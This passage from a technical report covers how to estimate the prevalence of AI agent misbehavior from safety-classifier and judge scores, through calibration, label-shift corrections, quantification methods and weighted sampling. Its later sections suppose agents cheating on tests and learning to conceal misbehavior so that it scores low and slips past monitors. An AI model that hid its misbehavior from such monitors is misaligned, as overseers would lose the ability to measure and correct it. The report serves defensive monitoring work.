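with a and b chosen to make the observed labels as likely as possible. In the example, a is 1.03 and b is −2.31. A score of 0.7 has log-odds of 0.85, so az + b is −1.44 and the probability is 19 percent.

Temperature scaling, which Hu used on the content moderators described earlier, drops b and divides z by a single number. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, found it surprisingly effective for image and document classifiers, which tended to be overconfident. Temperature scaling fails in the example because the classifier's scores are consistently too high. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, and zero divided by any number is still zero, so the probability stays at 50 percent even though only 3 percent of those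 transcripts are bad. The best divisor is 0.97, which barely changes the scores and leaves the average probability at 32 percent when the true share is 9 percent.

### Why calibrated scores average to the prevalence

If S is a calibrated score, then P(Y = 1 | S) = S, and the proof takes two lines:

E[S] = E[P(Y = 1 | S)], because the scores are calibrated,

E[P(Y = 1 | S)] = P(Y = 1), by the law of total probability.

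The left side is the average score and the right side is the prevalence. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (Moreo, 2025) proves the same result by counting. If 200 items have a calibrated score of 0.3, then 60 of them are positive, and their scores also add up to 60. Adding the scores across all groups therefore gives the total number of positives.

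Moreo also proves the converse. Anyone with a perfect method for estimating prevalence could calibrate a classifier by applying the method separately to the items at each score. Perfectly calibrating a classifier for new, unlabelled traffic is at least as hard as estimating the prevalence of misbehavior in that traffic.

The average probability can be right even if the individual probabilities are wrong, as long as the errors cancel. In the table, Platt scaling predicts nine bad transcripts at a score of 0.5, where there are three, and eight at a score of 0.3, where there are twelve, but its total of 90 is correct. The total is always correct on the labelled set used to fit Platt scaling, because the best value of b makes the average probability match the share of bad labels.

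Medical statisticians call this weaker property mean calibration, or calibration-in-the-large. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) ranks it as the least strict of four levels of calibration. A simple check is to divide the observed number of cases by the number expected from the model's probabilities. A ratio above 1 means the probabilities are too low on average.

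A correct average is poor evidence that the scores are calibrated. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) give an example in which half the items score 0.25 and half score 0.75, but the true shares of positives in those groups are 75% and 25%. The average score matches the overall share of positives, 50%, even though every score is off by 50 percentage points.

Calibrating scores with a fixed formula, without fitting it to labels, does not guarantee that even their average is correct. *Challenges in the calibration of tree-based models for imbalanced classification* (2024) compared two classifiers that differed in one training setting. Their average predictions were almost identical before calibration, but afterwards one average was 4.9 percent larger than the other. Without labels, an analyst could not have determined from the scores which average to report.

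### Why the curve fails on a new population

Under label shift, the true probability at every score changes according to the prior-odds formula, so the whole curve moves. If the prevalence in the example falls from 9 to 3 percent, the share of bad transcripts falls from 50 to 24 percent at a score of 0.9 and from 20 to 7 percent at a score of 0.7. The next table shows what happens if the company keeps using the old curve from the binning column.

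| True prevalence | Estimate from the old curve |
|---|---|
| 3% | 7.4% |
| 9% | 9.0% |
| 27% | 13.8% |

The estimate moves in the right direction, but by only about a quarter of the true change. The old calibration curve gives bad transcripts an average probability of 33 percent and fine ones 7 percent, and the difference between those averages determines how much the estimate moves. Igiraneza and colleagues describe the extreme case, where an item's contents are uninformative and the classifier can only return the prevalence in its training data. A weak classifier therefore gives estimates that stay close to the old prevalence.

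Hospitals have the same problem. *ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes models that predict, before laboratory results arrive, whether an infection will resist antibiotics. It says the prevalence in the training data is "baked into every calibrated output". Its web application therefore lets a hospital enter its own resistance rate and adjusts each prediction to match, on the assumption that only prevalence differs between hospitals. This works for a hospital that already tracks resistance. A safety team usually can't do the same, because the local prevalence of misbehavior is the number it is trying to find.

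Covariate shift can also move the curve. Wu and Resnick explain in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) that this can happen when two kinds of item receive the same score and one kind becomes more common. In the earlier bank example, the growth of low-risk database work cut the share of bad transcripts at a score of 0.8 from 18.1 to 2.9 percent, but a curve from before the change would still give 18.1 percent. The curve would stay correct if each score belonged to only one kind of item, but a classifier that reduces a long transcript to one number will almost always give the same score to very different transcripts.

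A company can reduce this problem by calibrating within each group. If it had measured the rates for coding tasks and database work separately, it could have applied them to the new mix and obtained 2.9 percent. Researchers call calibration within many overlapping groups multicalibration. *MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The method trains decision trees on each item's features and current score, corrects the score, and repeats until the predictions stop improving on held-out data. Engineers choose the features but don't have to list the groups. In live tests, it did significantly better than Platt scaling on 24 of 27 models.

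Those tests did not measure prevalence in a new population, but theoretical results support using multicalibration to do so. *HappyMap* (2023) describes a theorem showing that a predictor calibrated within suitable groups can make estimates for unseen populations about as accurately as the best of a chosen set of methods for reweighting the old data. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) extends this approach. Both results assume covariate shift, so they would not help if agents started hiding their shortcuts, making transcripts that look the same as before more likely to be bad.

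No method can correct the curve without new labels or an assumption about what has stayed the same. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two imaginary populations in which every item looks identical, but 25 percent of items are positive in one and 75 percent are positive in the other. A method that uses only unlabelled items must give the same estimate for both, so it is wrong by at least 25 percentage points for one.

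### Rare misbehavior and the low scores

When misbehavior is rare, nearly all transcripts have scores near zero, so a tiny error in their estimated rate can affect the overall estimate more than all the high-scoring transcripts do. The running example has about 990,000 transcripts with low scores and 10,000 with high ones. Suppose the calibration curve is perfect for the high scores but estimates a rate of 0.1 percent for the low ones when the true rate is 0.02 percent.

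| Group | Transcripts | True rate | Truly bad | Fitted rate | Estimated bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 990,000 | 0.02% | 198 | 0.1% | 990 |
| High scores | 10,000 | 8% | 800 | 8% | 800 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 0.10% | 998 | 0.18% | 1,790 |

An error of 0.08 percentage points in the fitted rate for low scores makes the overall estimate 79 percent too high. To raise the estimate as much, the fitted rate for high scores would have to be about 16 percent instead of 8. Reviewers would soon notice an error that large because they read the high-scoring transcripts, but they rarely read the low-scoring ones.

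The usual measures of calibration would not reveal the problem either, because the error adds only 0.08 points to the average calibration error. A classifier could have one hundredth of the calibration error of the best guard model in Lek and colleagues' comparison and still overstate the prevalence by 79 percent.

Labels from the low-scoring group help, but a great many are needed. A random sample of 5,000 low-scoring transcripts would contain one bad one on average. There is a 37 percent chance that it would contain none, in which case binning would estimate the group's rate as zero and the overall estimate would fall to 0.08 percent. If the sample contained three, the overall estimate would be 0.14 percent. Platt scaling avoids an estimate of exactly zero by assuming an S-shaped curve. With so few bad examples at low scores, the fitted rate there depends largely on that assumption and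 on the labels at higher scores.

### An early attempt to add an upper bound

*Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks* (Torabi, Arora and colleagues, 2021), a paper written at Facebook, describes a system that estimates how much forbidden content remains after automatic removal. Prevalence can be as low as 0.001 to 0.01 percent, and people label only about 1,000 items a day for each policy, so on many days they find no violations. The researchers say that uncalibrated scores are good enough for removing obvious violations but unsuitable for estimating prevalence, because even small systematic errors add up over billions of items.

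The company's simpler method divides the scores into 5 to 10 ranges of equal width. For each range, it combines the recent labels with a weak prior assumption to get a probability distribution for the true rate. It then weights each range by its share of all content and adds the results. For rare violations, the company reports the 97.5th percentile of the total as an upper bound. A more elaborate method uses 100 ranges and assumes that neighboring ones have similar rates, so estimates for ranges with few labels also use labels from nearby ranges.

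The prior assumption keeps the estimated rate above zero even when nobody has found a violation. It has the same effect as adding one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item, divided equally among the ranges. With five ranges, a range with 200 labels and no violations gets an average rate of 0.2/200.4, or about 0.1 percent. This matches the fitted rate in the example above, so a prior that looks negligible can dominate the estimate when there are few labels. The prior is a reasonable choice for an upper bound, since the researchers would rather overstate prevalence than understate it.

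Researchers tested two new methods for estimating prevalence on real scores, with simulated labels drawn from a calibration curve that experts had fitted to past data. They compared the methods with bootstrapping, which repeatedly resamples the labelled items to see how much the estimate varies. For a policy with a prevalence of 0.03 percent, the new methods' upper bounds were too low about 2.5 percent of the time, as intended, once there were more than 20,000 labels. With fewer labels, the new methods tended to overestimate prevalence, while bootstrapping often gave bounds that were far too low. At 30,000 labels, the average 95 percent interval was 0.04 percentage points wide, more than the prevalence itself. For another policy, with a prevalence of 0.26 percent, the new methods needed 50,000 labels and bootstrapping needed at least 100,000.

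The system largely avoids the problem of applying the curve to a new population, because it keeps refitting the curve to recent labels from the content it measures. But collecting 30,000 labels takes about 30 days, and the curve may change in that time. The simulation used one fixed curve, so it didn't test the effect of such a change. The upper bound accounts for uncertainty from having few labels, but it might not hold if a new kind of violation appeared halfway through the month.

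Facebook's data also give companies a reason to be careful with isotonic regression, which fits a curve that cannot fall as scores rise. The true rate of violations often fell at the very highest scores, because the platform had already removed the most obvious violations there, so isotonic regression would misestimate the rate at those scores.

### How far off are current judges and safety classifiers?

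In a recent comparison of 13 guard models, Lek and colleagues found average calibration errors between 8.75 and 25.77 percentage points. A single model's error could also vary widely between data sets. Granite Guardian 3.0 2B had an error of 3 points on one set of responses and 65 points on PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. WildGuard's error ranged from 2 to 24 points.

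These figures measure the gap between a model's confidence in whichever label it chose and how often that label was right. Opposite errors can cancel, so the figures do not translate directly into errors in prevalence. Suppose half of all items score 0.9 and 80 percent of them are unsafe, while the other half score 0.1 and none are unsafe. The model is 90 percent confident in every label and right 90 percent of the time, so its calibration error is zero. But its average score is 50 percent, while the true prevalence is 40 percent. A company that wants to estimate prevalence should therefore compare the average score directly with the share of items that are actually unsafe.

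Calibrating a classifier on one data set often does little to reduce its calibration error on others. Liu and colleagues fitted temperature scaling to a set of prompts called XSTest and applied it to other sets. For the first version of Llama Guard, the error on XSTest fell from 20.5 to 9.4 percent, but the average over seven prompt sets fell only from 28.5 to 26.3 percent. For MD-Judge, which had the lowest average error on model responses, the same procedure raised that average from 11.4 to 14.5 percent.

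Language models that judge answers have similar problems. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) describes these judges as systematically overconfident. Afrin and Shihab asked eight small models for the probability that an answer was correct, on eight tasks ranging from math to summarization. They calibrated each judge on one task and tested it on another, for 448 combinations in all. The last column of the table shows how often calibration increased the average squared error of the probabilities.

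| Method | Average calibration error | Made worse |
|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 39.3 points | |
| Platt scaling, labels from the old task | 37.1 points | 34% |
| Platt scaling with a label-shift correction | 43.9 points | 49% |
| Temperature scaling, labels from the old task | 28.1 points | 13% |
| Temperature scaling, 16 labels from the new task | 25.4 points | 9% |

The label-shift correction had worked in simulations where only prevalence changed, so its failure here suggests that real tasks differ in other ways. The exact errors are uncertain because each test used only 24 answers, and small samples tend to inflate the measured error. Larger judges started with better probabilities, but reusing old calibration curves was still unsafe. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, Platt scaling with labels from another task made the probabilities worse on average, while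 using 16 labels from the new task improved them.

Sixteen labels can help calibrate a judge that is overconfident about a common outcome, because temperature scaling only has to pull its probabilities toward 50 percent. But they would be almost useless for rare misbehavior. At a prevalence of 0.1 percent, 16 random transcripts have a 98 percent chance of containing no misbehavior, and pulling a score of 0.1 percent toward 50 percent makes the prevalence estimate worse.

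## Which methods estimate prevalence when the population has changed?

George Forman named the task of quantification in 2005, although researchers were already tracking changes in class shares in the 1960s. In Forman's fuller 2008 definition, cited by Tasche, a program takes a whole batch of unlabelled cases and "returns its best estimate of the number of cases in each class". The program may not assume that its labelled examples are a random sample of the new population. Quantification is a separate task because populations change. If agents and their users never changed, a company could label one random sample of transcripts and report the same prevalence every month.

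An old calibration curve biases estimates toward the old prevalence, as the previous section showed. Several quantification methods remove this bias without any new labels, but they have to assume something about the new population that its scores can't confirm.

### What the scores alone can't settle

The table shows two populations of a million transcripts with exactly the same scores. Population A is the running example.

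| Score | All transcripts | Bad in population A | Bad in population B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or more | 1,399 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 9,391 | 400 | 4,000 |
| Below 0.7 | 989,210 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 (0.1%) | 10,000 (1%) |

In population B, misbehavior is ten times as common, but half of it scores below the threshold of 0.7. There are also fewer false alarms, so the number of flags is still 10,790. As with Afrin and Shihab's two imaginary populations, a method that uses only the new scores must give the same estimate for both. Collecting ten million transcripts instead of one million wouldn't help, because the two populations would still have the same proportion of transcripts in each band.

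Fiksel, Datta and colleagues (2021) explain in *Generalized Bayes Quantification Learning under Dataset Shift* that the mix of classifier outputs depends on both the error rates and the class shares, and that many combinations of the two produce the same mix. For example, a flawed classifier produces the same mix as a perfect classifier would on a population whose prevalence equals the flawed classifier's flag rate. The 10,790 flags in the table could therefore also have come from a perfect classifier and 10,790 bad transcripts.

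Every method that works without new labels has to reuse some property of the old labelled data. Wu and Resnick describe two such properties. One is the calibration curve, which the company can apply to the new scores if it is stable. The other is the pair of score distributions, one for bad transcripts and one for fine ones. These stay the same under label shift, and most quantification methods rely on them.

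### Three methods that rely on label shift

In the previous section's sample of 1,000 transcripts, the agent had ignored an instruction in 90. In this example, the rate later rises from 9 to 27 percent, while bad and fine transcripts each keep their old score distributions. The company knows the first two columns of percentages below from its old labels, and the third from its new traffic. The last two columns show the score distribution the new traffic would have if prevalence were 20 or 35 percent.

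| Score | Bad, old labels | Fine, old labels | New traffic | If prevalence were 20% | If prevalence were 35% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 54.4% | 41.2% | 44.6% | 37.3% |
| 0.3 | 13.3% | 20.7% | 18.7% | 19.2% | 18.1% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 10.7% | 8.7% | 9.2% | 8.1% |
| 0.7 | 22.2% | 8.8% | 12.4% | 11.5% | 13.5% |
| 0.9 | 55.6% | 5.5% | 19.0% | 15.5% | 23.0% |

**Expectation maximization** is the method that Saerens and colleagues published in 2002 together with their formula for adjusting probabilities to a new prevalence. It works as follows:

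1. Start with the old calibration curve and average its probabilities over the new traffic. This gives 13.8 percent, the same estimate as in the previous section.
2. Use the prior-odds formula to recalculate every transcript's probability as if prevalence were 13.8 percent. At a score of 0.9, the probability rises from 50 to 62 percent.
3. Average the new probabilities, which gives 18.1 percent.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimate stops moving.

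The next estimates are 21.4, 23.6 and 25.0 percent, and the sequence settles at 27 percent. The method assumes label shift and also that the scores were calibrated on the old data. Igiraneza and colleagues expect it to produce larger errors than other methods when that calibration is imperfect.

**Mixture matching** tries many values for the prevalence. For each one, it mixes the two old score distributions in that proportion and compares the result with the new traffic. In the table, a mixture with 20 percent bad transcripts has too few high scores, and one with 35 percent has too many. A mixture with 27 percent fits exactly, though with real samples the best fit would leave a small gap. Versions of the method differ mainly in how finely they divide the scores and how they measure the gap. A popular measure is the Hellinger distance, which is based on the differences between the square roots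 of the shares.

A large remaining gap suggests that at least one of the old distributions no longer applies, but a small gap doesn't show that both still apply. For example, if the company used population A's distributions to estimate the prevalence in population B, the mixture would fit perfectly at 0.1 percent, even though the true prevalence is 1 percent.

**Median sweep**, which Forman proposed, applies adjusted classify and count at many thresholds and takes the median of the estimates. Suppose 1,000 new transcripts include 420, 170, 100, 125 and 185 at the five scores, from lowest to highest. These counts differ slightly from the table because of chance.

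| Flag scores of at least | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Flag rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 94.4% | 45.6% | 58.0% | 25.4% |
| 0.5 | 81.1% | 24.9% | 41.0% | 28.6% |
| 0.7 | 77.8% | 14.3% | 31.0% | 26.3% |
| 0.9 | 55.6% | 5.5% | 18.5% | 26.0% |

The median estimate is 26.2 percent. A company using only the 0.5 threshold would have reported 28.6 percent. Forman recommends leaving out thresholds where Youden's J is below 0.25, because dividing by a small J makes the estimate unstable. Wu and Resnick note that taking the median has no theoretical justification, though it has worked well in practice.

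### Training a classifier to count

Some researchers have tried to avoid corrections by training a classifier so that its flag rate equals the prevalence. An ordinary classifier is trained to label as many items correctly as possible. A classifier for quantification is also trained to produce as many false positives as missed cases, so that the two cancel out in the flag rate.

A classifier chosen only for getting the total right can fail when prevalence changes. If 9 percent of the labelled transcripts are positive, a program that flags a random 9 percent gets the total right, but it would still flag 9 percent after prevalence rose to 27 percent. Researchers therefore combine the accuracy of the count with a measure of how well the classifier recognizes positives. Tasche studied one such combination, the Q-measure, and found that it can produce a classifier whose count is wrong even on the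 training data.

As an earlier section explained, even a perfect balance on the training data lasts only while prevalence stays about the same. The method therefore assumes that almost nothing relevant has changed, which makes it a poor choice for measuring change. Early experiments gave mixed results on how well it works. Tasche cites two papers in which specially trained classifiers did about as well as corrected ones or better, and another in which correcting the specially trained classifiers' counts still helped.

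### Comparing the methods

*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021) tested 24 methods on 40 data sets in more than five million runs. In the main experiments, positives made up 5 to 90 percent of the training items and 0 to 90 percent of the test items. The table shows average errors in the estimated prevalence, which are half the published figures because those add the errors for positives and negatives.

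| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Median sweep | 5.3 points |
| Mixture matching with 10 score ranges (DyS) | 5.7 points |
| Expectation maximization | 6.7 points |
| Adjusted classify and count, one threshold | 13.9 points |
| Classify and count | 26.5 points |
| Support vector machines trained for quantification, two versions | 20.7 and 29.3 points |
| Decision forest trained for quantification | 27.4 points |
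| The same forest with adjusted counts | 14.5 points |

No method was best on every data set. Median sweep had the lowest error on most of them but did very badly on one with only yes-or-no features, perhaps because the classifier's scores were extreme and the researchers had rounded them. The classifiers trained for quantification were among the worst methods, and adjusting the forest's counts cut its error almost in half. These results make it hard to recommend training for quantification as a replacement for correction.

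The ranking of methods changed when there were three to five classes instead of two. Errors were generally several times as large, and median sweep and DyS lost their advantage to methods that handle all the classes together, such as expectation maximization. This matters for a safety team that wants separate figures for deception, sabotage and data leaks. If the team ran a two-class method once for each kind of misbehavior, the "negative" class in each run would include the other kinds, so its score distribution would change whenever their mix did.

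Igiraneza and colleagues looked at uncertainty as well as average error. Their method, Precise Quantifier, divides the scores into eight ranges with equal numbers of labelled items. It then estimates the share of positives and the share of negatives that fall in each range, together with the new prevalence. The resulting interval reflects the limited numbers of both labels and new items. A 90 percent interval should contain the true prevalence in about 90 percent of tests, a property called coverage. Among methods that achieve this, the one with the narrowest intervals is the most informative.

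One comparison tested Precise Quantifier against 11 other methods on simulated data, product and film reviews, and genetic sequences used to predict whether HIV resists certain antibodies. With 1,000 labelled items and 1,000 new ones, Precise Quantifier had the narrowest intervals with adequate coverage once the classifier's AUC reached 0.86. It also had the narrowest when there were more than half as many labelled items as new ones. When labels were scarcer, this advantage tended to disappear. With 250 labels and 1,000 new reviews, expectation maximization was at least as precise on two data sets, and its average error was lower in several of the tests on real data.

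The study also shows that intervals can contain the true prevalence less often than their stated confidence level implies. When the researchers raised all the scores without changing their order, coverage fell for methods that use score ranges of fixed width. Dividing the scores into 16 or 32 ranges could also reduce coverage.

Schumacher and colleagues found that tuning the underlying classifiers did little to improve the best two-class methods, but Igiraneza and colleagues found that stronger classifiers reduced both the error and the width of the intervals. The results may differ partly because tuning an existing classifier changes its accuracy much less than accuracy varied in the second study's simulations, where the AUC ranged from 0.64 to 0.96.

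### Why most tests favor label-shift methods

In both comparisons, the researchers created the changed populations by drawing positives and negatives at random from a pool of labelled items, in whatever proportion they wanted. A test set with 30 percent positives, for example, could contain 75 positives and 175 negatives. Because the positives in every test set are a random sample from the same pool, as are the negatives, prevalence changes but the score distribution within each group stays the same, apart from chance.

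This procedure, known as the artificial prevalence protocol, goes back to Forman's 2005 paper. It builds in the same assumption as median sweep, mixture matching, expectation maximization and Precise Quantifier. The tests can therefore show which method works best under label shift, but not whether label shift is common. Researchers could instead use dated items and let prevalence vary naturally over time. González and colleagues explain that few do, because such data sets are rare and expensive, contain few separate test periods, and sometimes show little change.

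González and colleagues instead created several kinds of change deliberately. They trained each classifier on 5,000 Amazon reviews and estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. To simulate covariate shift, they varied the mix of book and electronics reviews. The table gives the average error in percentage points. In the last three columns, half of the training reviews were positive. "Full switch" means that the classifier was trained only on electronics reviews and tested only on book reviews, and "half switch" means that the share of book reviews rose by 50 percentage points from training to test.

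| Method | Only prevalence changes, by 50 points | Full switch, prevalence stays at 50% | Half switch, prevalence rises to 75% | Full switch, prevalence rises to 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | 16.7 | 10.7 | 9.3 | 23.1 |
| Average score | 16.1 | 6.5 | 11.3 | 21.3 |
| Adjusted classify and count | 8.8 | 14.7 | 3.8 | 22.5 |
| Adjusted average score | 3.9 | 10.9 | 3.2 | 19.0 |
| Mixture matching (DyS) | 2.9 | 14.2 | 3.2 | 18.8 |
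| Expectation maximization | 2.7 | 20.0 | 3.1 | 23.6 |

Expectation maximization had the lowest error when only prevalence changed and the highest when only the subject changed. In the second case, the true prevalence was still 50 percent, but the scores shifted because people write differently about books. The method treated this shift as a change in prevalence, and its estimate was off by 20 percentage points. Averaging the scores gave an error of 6.5 percentage points, because an average changes less when the scores shift.

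When prevalence and subject both changed moderately, the corrected methods were again much more accurate than the uncorrected ones, even though the label-shift assumption no longer held exactly. This is encouraging for a company whose traffic changes a little every month. When the subject changed completely, no method was accurate.

In another experiment, the researchers varied only the number of positive book reviews. This changed prevalence and, less visibly, the share of book reviews within the positive class. The corrected methods became less accurate. Classify and count became slightly more accurate, but only because two of its errors partly canceled out. An AI company would face the same situation if one type of misbehavior spread while the others stayed as common as before.

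The researchers also changed the definition of a positive review between training and testing, for example from three or more stars to four or more. Every method became less accurate as the difference between the definitions grew. González and colleagues know of no quantification method designed for such concept shift, and say there is no general way to reliably identify which type of shift has occurred.

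### A simulation with both assumptions

Wu and Resnick's *Calibrate-Extrapolate* (2024) shows how much a prevalence estimate can depend on whether researchers assume a stable calibration curve or stable score distributions. In the calibration phase, people label a sample from a base population, and researchers use it to estimate the calibration curve. In the extrapolation phase, researchers apply either the curve or the two score distributions to a new population without collecting more labels.

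The researchers simulated base and new populations of 20,000 items each, with a strong classifier that separated positives from negatives well and a weak one that didn't. In half of the simulations, the score distributions for positives and negatives stayed the same while prevalence changed. In the other half, the calibration curve stayed the same while the mix of scores changed. To calibrate, they drew up to 200 items from each tenth of the score range and fitted the curve by Platt scaling. They repeated everything 1,000 times with different samples.

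| What stays the same | Classifier | True base prevalence | Average raw score | Calibrated estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 20.0% | 39.7% | 20.4% (19.9 to 20.9%) |
| Score distributions | Weak | 20.0% | 35.4% | 19.7% (18.3 to 21.2%) |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 23.1% | 39.4% | 24.1% (23.6 to 24.7%) |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 31.2% | 39.5% | 31.3% (28.9 to 33.2%) |

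In the first row, the average raw score is almost twice the true prevalence, even though the classifier separates the classes well. Negatives made up 80 percent of the items and scored about 0.29 on average, so they added about 23 percentage points to the average. Calibration removed most of the error in every row, including those with a weak classifier, because the labels came from the population being measured.

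Mistakes mattered much more in the extrapolation phase, where the researchers estimated prevalence in the new population, once by mixture matching and once with the old calibration curve.

| What stays the same | Classifier | True new prevalence | Mixture matching | Old calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
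| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Every estimate was within two points of the true prevalence when it used the right assumption. With the wrong assumption, the strong classifier's estimates were off by 3 to 7 points, and the weak classifier's were off by 36 points in one case and 65 in the other.

In the simulation that produced the 98 percent estimate, the true share of positives was about 27 percent at the lowest scores and 38 percent at the highest, so positives and negatives had almost the same score distribution. High scores then became much more common in the new population. Mixture matching can account for such a change only by raising the estimated share of positives. Because positives were only slightly more likely than negatives to have high scores, the estimate had to rise a great deal to match the new scores.

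An estimate from the old calibration curve can never fall outside the curve's range. If the curve runs from 20 to 60 percent, the estimate for a population with 80 percent positives will be at most 60 percent. When the weak classifier's score distributions stayed the same and prevalence tripled from 20 to 60 percent, the curve's estimate rose only to 23.9 percent.

Neither error shows up in a confidence interval. The estimate was 98 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 92 to 100 percent, but the true value was 33 percent. The interval accounted for chance in drawing the labelled sample, but not for the possibility that the assumption was wrong.

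### Toxic comments on three platforms

Wu and Resnick then applied both methods to comments about the news on Reddit, Twitter/X and YouTube. They scored the comments for toxicity with the Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. For each of 15,564 news stories from 2022, they took the same number of comments from each platform, so that a platform wouldn't look more toxic just because its users commented more on divisive stories.

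For calibration, the researchers used comments posted in August 2021. That November, paid workers judged about 1,150 of them per platform. Five workers judged each comment, and the majority decided its label. A comment counted as toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make readers want to leave the discussion. The scores were much too high, since fewer than half of the comments that scored 0.5 were toxic. The calibration curves also differed between platforms. A YouTube comment with a score of 0.5 was more likely to be toxic than a Reddit or Twitter/X comment with the same score.

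In May 2022 the researchers noticed that the Perspective API had started giving many comments much lower scores. Because they still had their labelled comments from 2021, they could fit a separate calibration curve for the new version. Even so, the mixture matching estimates dropped sharply when the scores changed, as did the average raw score. The calibration curve estimates moved only slightly, up on Reddit and YouTube and down on Twitter/X.

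People on all three platforms probably did not become much more polite in the same week the classifier changed, so Wu and Resnick take the steadier estimates as a reason to prefer the calibration curve for this task. The argument is sensible but indirect, because nobody labelled comments from 2022 and the true prevalence that year is unknown.

The choice of method also affected the comparison between platforms. The researchers estimated that, over the year, 12.9 percent of comments were toxic on YouTube, 9.4 percent on Twitter/X and 7.8 percent on Reddit. But toward the end of 2022, Twitter/X ranked below Reddit under mixture matching and above it under the calibration curve. Sampling uncertainty was small compared with the gap between the two methods, so reporting only one method's estimates, with their narrow intervals, would have made the order of the platforms look far more certain than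 it was.

### Which assumption fits AI misbehavior?

Wu and Resnick suggest considering the direction of causation. If the label produces the text, as a disease produces symptoms, stable score distributions are more plausible. If the text comes first and people then judge it, as readers do with toxic comments, a stable calibration curve is more plausible, though it also requires that the mix of items at each score doesn't change much.

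AI misbehavior fits both descriptions. An agent that sets out to cheat on a test produces a transcript that reflects this, so the misbehavior comes before the text. But the official label comes from a reviewer who reads the finished transcript and compares it with a policy. It probably makes more sense to ask what has changed since the company last collected labels:

- **The agent changes.** If an update makes an old fault more frequent, label shift is a reasonable assumption. If a new model also writes differently or finds new ways to misbehave, both score distributions may change. Fiedler's comparison of Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 showed how different a judge's error rates can be for two models answering the same questions.
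- **The users change.** New customers bring new tasks, which is closer to covariate shift. A calibration curve for each type of task may still work, but a single curve for all traffic may not.
- **The policy changes.** This is concept shift, so neither assumption holds. The company can have reviewers judge its old labelled transcripts again under the new policy, which is often easier than starting over.
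- **The classifier changes.** The company can run the new version on its old labelled transcripts, as Wu and Resnick did with the Perspective API.

Several of these changes may happen in the same month. The company then has no good reason to trust either assumption without checking it.

Wu and Resnick propose one check that needs no new labels. Researchers run two independent classifiers on the same traffic and estimate prevalence with each one under both assumptions. If the two classifiers' estimates agree under one assumption and disagree under the other, the first assumption is more believable. The check can fail if agents start to misbehave in a way that neither classifier recognizes, because the estimates may then agree and both be too low.

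Fresh labels are a better test, and for common problems the company may not need many. In the earlier example, the same new traffic leads to an estimate of 27 percent under label shift and 13.8 percent with a stable calibration curve. The two assumptions also predict different shares of bad transcripts at each score:

| Score | Share bad if the score distributions are stable | Share bad if the calibration curve is stable |
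|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6% | 1% |
| 0.3 | 19% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 3% |
| 0.7 | 48% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 50% |

If reviewers read 100 random new transcripts with a score of 0.9, they should find about 79 bad ones under label shift and about 50 if the curve is stable. Chance would rarely move either number by more than ten, so this small sample would distinguish the two explanations. If the reviewers found 64, the company should probably reject both.

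The test is much weaker when misbehavior is rare. In the running example, agents might learn to conceal one kind of misbehavior, increasing the number of bad transcripts that score below 0.7 from 200 to 1,000. Prevalence would rise from 0.1 to 0.18 percent, with no change at the high scores. A sample of 1,000 low-scoring transcripts would contain one bad transcript on average, compared with 0.2 before. The reviewers could easily find none in either case and conclude that the old assumption still held.

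Fiksel and colleagues replace the old error rates with new ones estimated from a small labelled sample of the new population. They use the much larger set of unlabelled cases to estimate the mix of the classifier's outputs, then solve for the share of cases in each class. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, the labelled sample may have a different prevalence from the rest, provided that positives and negatives each look the same in both. They developed the method to estimate how common each cause of death is in places where few deaths have a confirmed cause. Deaths in hospitals, where doctors can often determine the cause, may have a different mix of causes from deaths at home, but a given disease is likely to produce similar symptoms in both places.

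A company that uses scores to choose which transcripts to label doesn't meet this condition. If it labels mostly flagged transcripts, most of the bad ones it finds will be flagged, and the classifier's sensitivity will look much higher than it is. The company can avoid this error with a method Wu and Resnick explain. It first estimates the share of bad transcripts at each score, then weights those shares by how common each score is in the whole population, and then calculates sensitivity or the score distributions.

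## How can uncalibrated scores help produce a valid estimate?

Suppose the safety team reads the 1,000 transcripts at the top of its queue and confirms 286 bad ones. This gives a lower bound on prevalence but not an estimate of it. The other 999,000 transcripts had no chance of selection, so the labels would be the same whether those transcripts contained no bad ones, 714, or 50,000.

The company could train a model on the reviewed cases and use it to predict the rest, but the reviewed cases are not typical. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022) tested this approach on US tax returns from 2006 to 2014 in *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*. Auditors had already examined all of these returns, so the researchers knew the right answers. Each year, a simulated program selected for audit the 600 returns with the highest predicted underpayment, out of more than 10,000.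 A model trained on the selected returns then estimated the average underpayment across all returns, with a bias of 16.4 percent.

### Weighting labels by the chance of selection

To get a valid estimate, the company can choose transcripts at random, giving some a higher chance of selection than others. It has to know each transcript's chance, and no chance can be zero. Let qᵢ be the chance of selecting transcript i, let yᵢ be 1 if it is bad and 0 if it is fine, and let N be the number of transcripts. Then

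estimated prevalence = (1/N) × the sum of yᵢ/qᵢ over the selected transcripts.

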